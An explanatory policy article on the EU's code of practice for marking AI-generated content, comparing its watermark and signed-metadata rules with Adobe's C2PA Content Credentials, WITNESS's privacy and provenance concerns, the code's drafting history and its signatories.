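The detailed history that makes Content Credentials attractive can also reveal personal information. WITNESS complained that the first draft of the code contained no privacy safeguards. It asked for a rule that marks and provenance records contain no personally identifiable information by default. Where such data was strictly necessary, it wanted companies to collect as little as possible, follow data protection law and avoid exposing the data widely.

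Masnick recounts a scenario from a WITNESS report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. During installation she enters her name, email address and country, as she would with any program. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. If the software has added her details to the file's record, they could identify her, even though she never used AI.

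"Durable" credentials could make this worse. WITNESS warned that persistent identifiers can let others profile people or link their activities across contexts. A watermark that leads to a stored record still works after the filmmaker has deleted the metadata, which makes the credential more robust but also harder for her to remove.

Neither Article 50 nor C2PA's two compulsory statements require this personal information, so a manifest can identify the AI generator without naming its user. WITNESS itself wants records to include the "recipe" of a work, meaning the mixture of human and AI contributions, but not who made it. A provider can therefore meet the privacy objection and still use C2PA if its software leaves names out unless the user chooses to add them.

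## How far does the transparency code follow Adobe's position, and what has Adobe done?

The final code requires most AI-generated images, audio and video to carry both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which is close to the combination Adobe promotes. But the code does not mention Adobe or C2PA, and the detailed history that sets Content Credentials apart from a simple AI flag is optional. Adobe was not a signatory on 18 November 2026, but it has extended automatic C2PA metadata to generative AI output across its products.

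### What signatories must do

The final code, which the European Commission published in June 2026, requires providers to mark content in at least two layers until a single technique can pass all four legal tests. The rule covers images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs.

One layer is metadata (Measure 1.1.1). It must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and the company must digitally sign and time-stamp it. For the picture of the flooded Lisbon street, the generator would have to attach an AI flag but would not have to include the designer's prompt or a list of later edits. The other layer is an imperceptible watermark that is hard to separate from the content (Measure 1.1.2).

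Signatories have to pass the tests with all their marks taken together, so losing a manifest in a screenshot doesn't breach the code if the watermark survives. The marks should withstand screenshots, compression, cropping, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. An ordinary Content Credential therefore meets about half of the basic requirement, and Adobe's "durable" version could meet all of it.

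The code allows a few exceptions. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark at all. One layer is also enough for some physical products whose output can't leave a closed environment. These exceptions are much narrower than the one-mark rule for lower-risk output that Adobe's trade associations asked for in July. Companies may also use a different technique, even a single one, if they can prove to regulators that it performs at least as well. A company relying on metadata alone would have to show that this was as robust as metadata and a watermark together.

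Fingerprinting is optional, and a company can't rely on it alone (Measure 1.1.3).

Signatories must also make their best efforts to keep metadata that is already in a file (Measure 1.2). If the newspaper's picture editor uploads the Lisbon picture to another company's AI editor, that company shouldn't remove the Content Credentials, though it may update them to keep the record accurate. Signatories must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, but providers of open-source systems only have to advise against it. The code only encourages social networks and search engines to preserve metadata, so it does little about uploads, where credentials are often lost.

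Measure 1.3 encourages companies to record details besides the AI flag, such as the name of the AI system, the company behind it, the time and the type of edit, but this is also optional.

### Why the interoperability rule favours C2PA

Measure 3.4 requires marking and detection to work across different companies' systems. The drafters acknowledged that the necessary standards had yet to be developed, "except for digitally signed metadata", and set the deadlines accordingly. Signatories must use "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata from the day Article 50(2) applies. They have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a way of making their watermarking systems work together. They could agree on a common method of querying detectors, put a public signal in each file that points to the right detector, or share one detector.

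C2PA benefits because it is already a public specification with free reading tools and several large users. A company would struggle to call its own new signed format an established standard. C2PA also makes it easier to provide detection, because the code accepts a public specification as one way to do so. Signatories must still offer an interface that suits the people who will see the content.

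The news standards body IPTC goes further, arguing that for signed metadata "the only technology that meets these criteria is C2PA". It also interprets the optional measures on adding richer information as referring to C2PA and CAWG, a companion format that lets publishers add their own statements to a manifest. The first claim is plausible as a description of the market in 2026, but the code describes what the metadata must do, so another open standard could qualify if companies adopted it widely. The second is more speculative, because the drafters referred only to "relevant standards".

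The Commission's Guidelines are less specific. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the technical advice as very high-level and notes that the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards.

### What changed between the drafts

The only reference to Adobe in any version of the code is in an appendix to the first draft. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) included Adobe's icon among its sample labels to show how a viewer might click on a label to find out what AI had changed. A caption explained that the icon can hold "Content Credentials". The other samples included an icon made with ChatGPT, and the drafters stressed that all the samples were only illustrations, so the inclusion of Adobe's icon is weak evidence that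 they preferred its technology. The final code has icons designed by the AI Office and leaves the clickable layer to a task force.

The first draft's provenance rules mattered more. Where technically feasible, companies would have had to record a file's origin and chain of edits, including edits by humans. They would also have had to use fingerprinting or logging where other marks were insufficient, and offer a signed certificate for plain text. A technology built to record a file's history would have been well placed to meet these rules.

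By March 2026, the drafters had made all of these measures optional. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explained that they had made elements beyond the scope of the AI Act voluntary.

Yet in other ways, the second draft came closest to describing "durable" Content Credentials. Signatories would have had to adopt an open standard for "signed provenance manifests" and include an identifier in the metadata that a watermark could refer to. The watermark was to back up the metadata. Images, audio and video would have needed an additional watermark that anyone could read, containing that identifier and pointing to the provider's detection tool.

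The final code has a broader rule on metadata standards and doesn't require a link between the two layers. The watermark has to let people detect that the company's AI made or changed the content, but it doesn't have to lead them to a stored manifest. The public watermark is now only one of the options for interoperability. A company can therefore comply without the recovery system that makes Adobe's credentials "durable".

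### The case for a compulsory history

In July, WITNESS (2026) welcomed the code's layered marking and free detection tools but complained that it "makes the most important part optional". It wanted companies to provide a privacy-preserving record of where content came from and how it was changed. If a photograph of Lisbon carried only an AI flag, readers couldn't tell whether someone had used AI to remove a passer-by or to add a flood.

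The drafters had a sound legal reason for not requiring a content history, since Article 50(2) requires content to be detectable as artificial and doesn't mention its history. WITNESS also warned that basic labels are easily lost when people edit or reshare content. A compulsory history wouldn't fix this by itself, because it would normally sit in the same removable metadata as the label. The second draft's link between watermark and metadata would have helped more.

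WITNESS also wanted compulsory marking for openly released models, more public reporting and independent oversight. It will have further chances to press for these changes, because the European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years.

### Does the code match what Adobe wanted?

Adobe's detailed wishes for the code aren't public, so the comparison has to rely on its general statements and the design of its products.

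| Rule in the final code | Adobe's documented position | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory signed metadata (1.1.1) | Promotes signed C2PA records | Matched |
| Compulsory imperceptible watermark (1.1.2) | Includes a watermark in "durable" credentials, but has made no known public call for a mandate | Partly matched |
| Optional fingerprinting (1.1.3) | Includes fingerprinting in "durable" credentials | Partly matched |
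| Preservation of existing metadata (1.2) | Preserves C2PA metadata in its own supported workflows | Matched |
| Optional richer provenance (1.3) | Promotes Content Credentials as a "nutrition label" for digital content | Partly matched |
| Established standards for metadata, several options for watermarks (3.4) | Wants standards bodies to adopt C2PA's work as the leading standard | Partly matched |

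None of these rules conflicts with Adobe's position. However, Adobe favours using metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together, so almost any workable code would have matched part of what it promotes.

Adobe and the code differ most clearly on visible labels. Adobe's chief legal officer has rejected visible marks as a default, while the code requires deployers to give deepfakes a label that people can recognise without clicking anything. An icon that reveals the use of AI only when opened would not be enough. For providers, the code moved towards Adobe's preference. The first draft required AI systems to offer a visible label, switched on by default, but later versions made this feature optional.

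Even a close match between the code and Adobe's position would not prove that Adobe influenced the code. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also support C2PA. Google and OpenAI also use the SynthID watermark, so a rule combining signed metadata with a watermark suits both companies. WITNESS argued for using several marking methods together from a human rights perspective. The Act's preamble had already listed metadata, watermarks and cryptographic methods in 2024.

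The six experts who wrote the code also had many other sources. For the first draft alone, Bontcheva and colleagues had 187 written submissions, three workshops and academic studies commissioned by the AI Office. They reported that layered marking was the approach respondents and experts recommended most. Hundreds of participants then gave feedback on that draft, as did member states and members of the European Parliament.

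If Adobe did press for rules that favoured Content Credentials, it seems, judging by the drafts, to have had only limited success. The compulsory history disappeared after the first draft, and the compulsory link between watermark and manifest after the second. The first change fits better with Google's complaint that the original draft went beyond the Act, though that doesn't prove Google caused it.

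### Who has signed

Adobe is not on the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, as updated on 18 November. By then 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them the provider section and 219 the deployer section, with some signing both. Signatories to the provider section include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Adobe was eligible to sign both as the provider of Firefly and as a supplier of marking tools.

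Adobe isn't on the list of signatories, and neither are the image generator Midjourney and the video company Runway. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies must accept a section as a whole, so a company's absence doesn't show which measures, if any, it objects to. Companies can still join at any time.

Staying out is not a breach of the Act, because signing is voluntary, but Adobe must show by other means that it complies.

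Companies that have signed the code can still use Adobe's marking tools. The second draft would have let them rely on outside suppliers only if those suppliers had also adhered to the code. The drafters later removed this condition but kept signatories responsible for the result.

### Automatic credentials in Adobe's products

In August 2026, the month Article 50 took effect, Adobe began extending automatic C2PA metadata to more of its products, even though AI systems already on the market had until December to comply. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026), the rollout covers Firefly, the design and video programs in Creative Cloud, the document software in Document Cloud, and the CX Enterprise marketing products. The web version of Firefly and some other apps added C2PA metadata before then. The rollout includes images, audio, video, documents and text, although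 support varies between programs. It also covers supported AI models from other companies when people use them in Adobe's products.

Adobe tells customers that the metadata appears when they create or modify content with "qualifying" generative AI tools, but not when they use traditional AI-powered features. Its FAQ doesn't define "qualifying". The Act's exemption for editing depends on what the AI does to the content, so Adobe's distinction between types of tool may not always match it. If someone used a generative tool to clean up a small blemish, for example, Adobe might add a mark that the law doesn't require.

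Users can't switch the metadata off. Adobe attributes this to new transparency laws, including the AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act. That explanation simplifies the EU rules, because Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark but lets the provider choose the technique.

The metadata may include the program, the AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated or modified the content. These fields go beyond the code's compulsory flag and are close to the optional details in Measure 1.3. Adobe doesn't list the user's name among the automatic fields. Adobe says that when someone combines several pictures, the new file gets its own record and keeps the histories of its sources. Adobe therefore offers much of the provenance information that WITNESS wanted the code to require.

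Adobe doesn't add visible labels automatically, since the Act leaves those to deployers, but it gives customers instructions for adding their own.

It is less clear whether Adobe's marking is robust enough. Adobe calls the metadata "durable", but says it is designed to stay with a file as it moves between compatible Adobe programs and outside platforms that support it. Adobe's "durable" credentials offer stronger protection, because a watermark or fingerprint can recover a lost record. Adobe's FAQ and rollout page discuss visible marks but don't mention an imperceptible watermark.

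This doesn't prove that Firefly's output has no such watermark, and Adobe sells lasting watermarks to business customers. But if Adobe relies on metadata alone for some images, it is doing less than the code requires of signatories and would have to convince regulators that its marking is robust.

Signatories' terms or documentation must prohibit removing the metadata. The FAQ and the rollout page don't include this ban either, though Adobe may have one elsewhere in its terms. Even with a ban, a user who can't switch the metadata off in Photoshop could still strip it from the finished file with other software.
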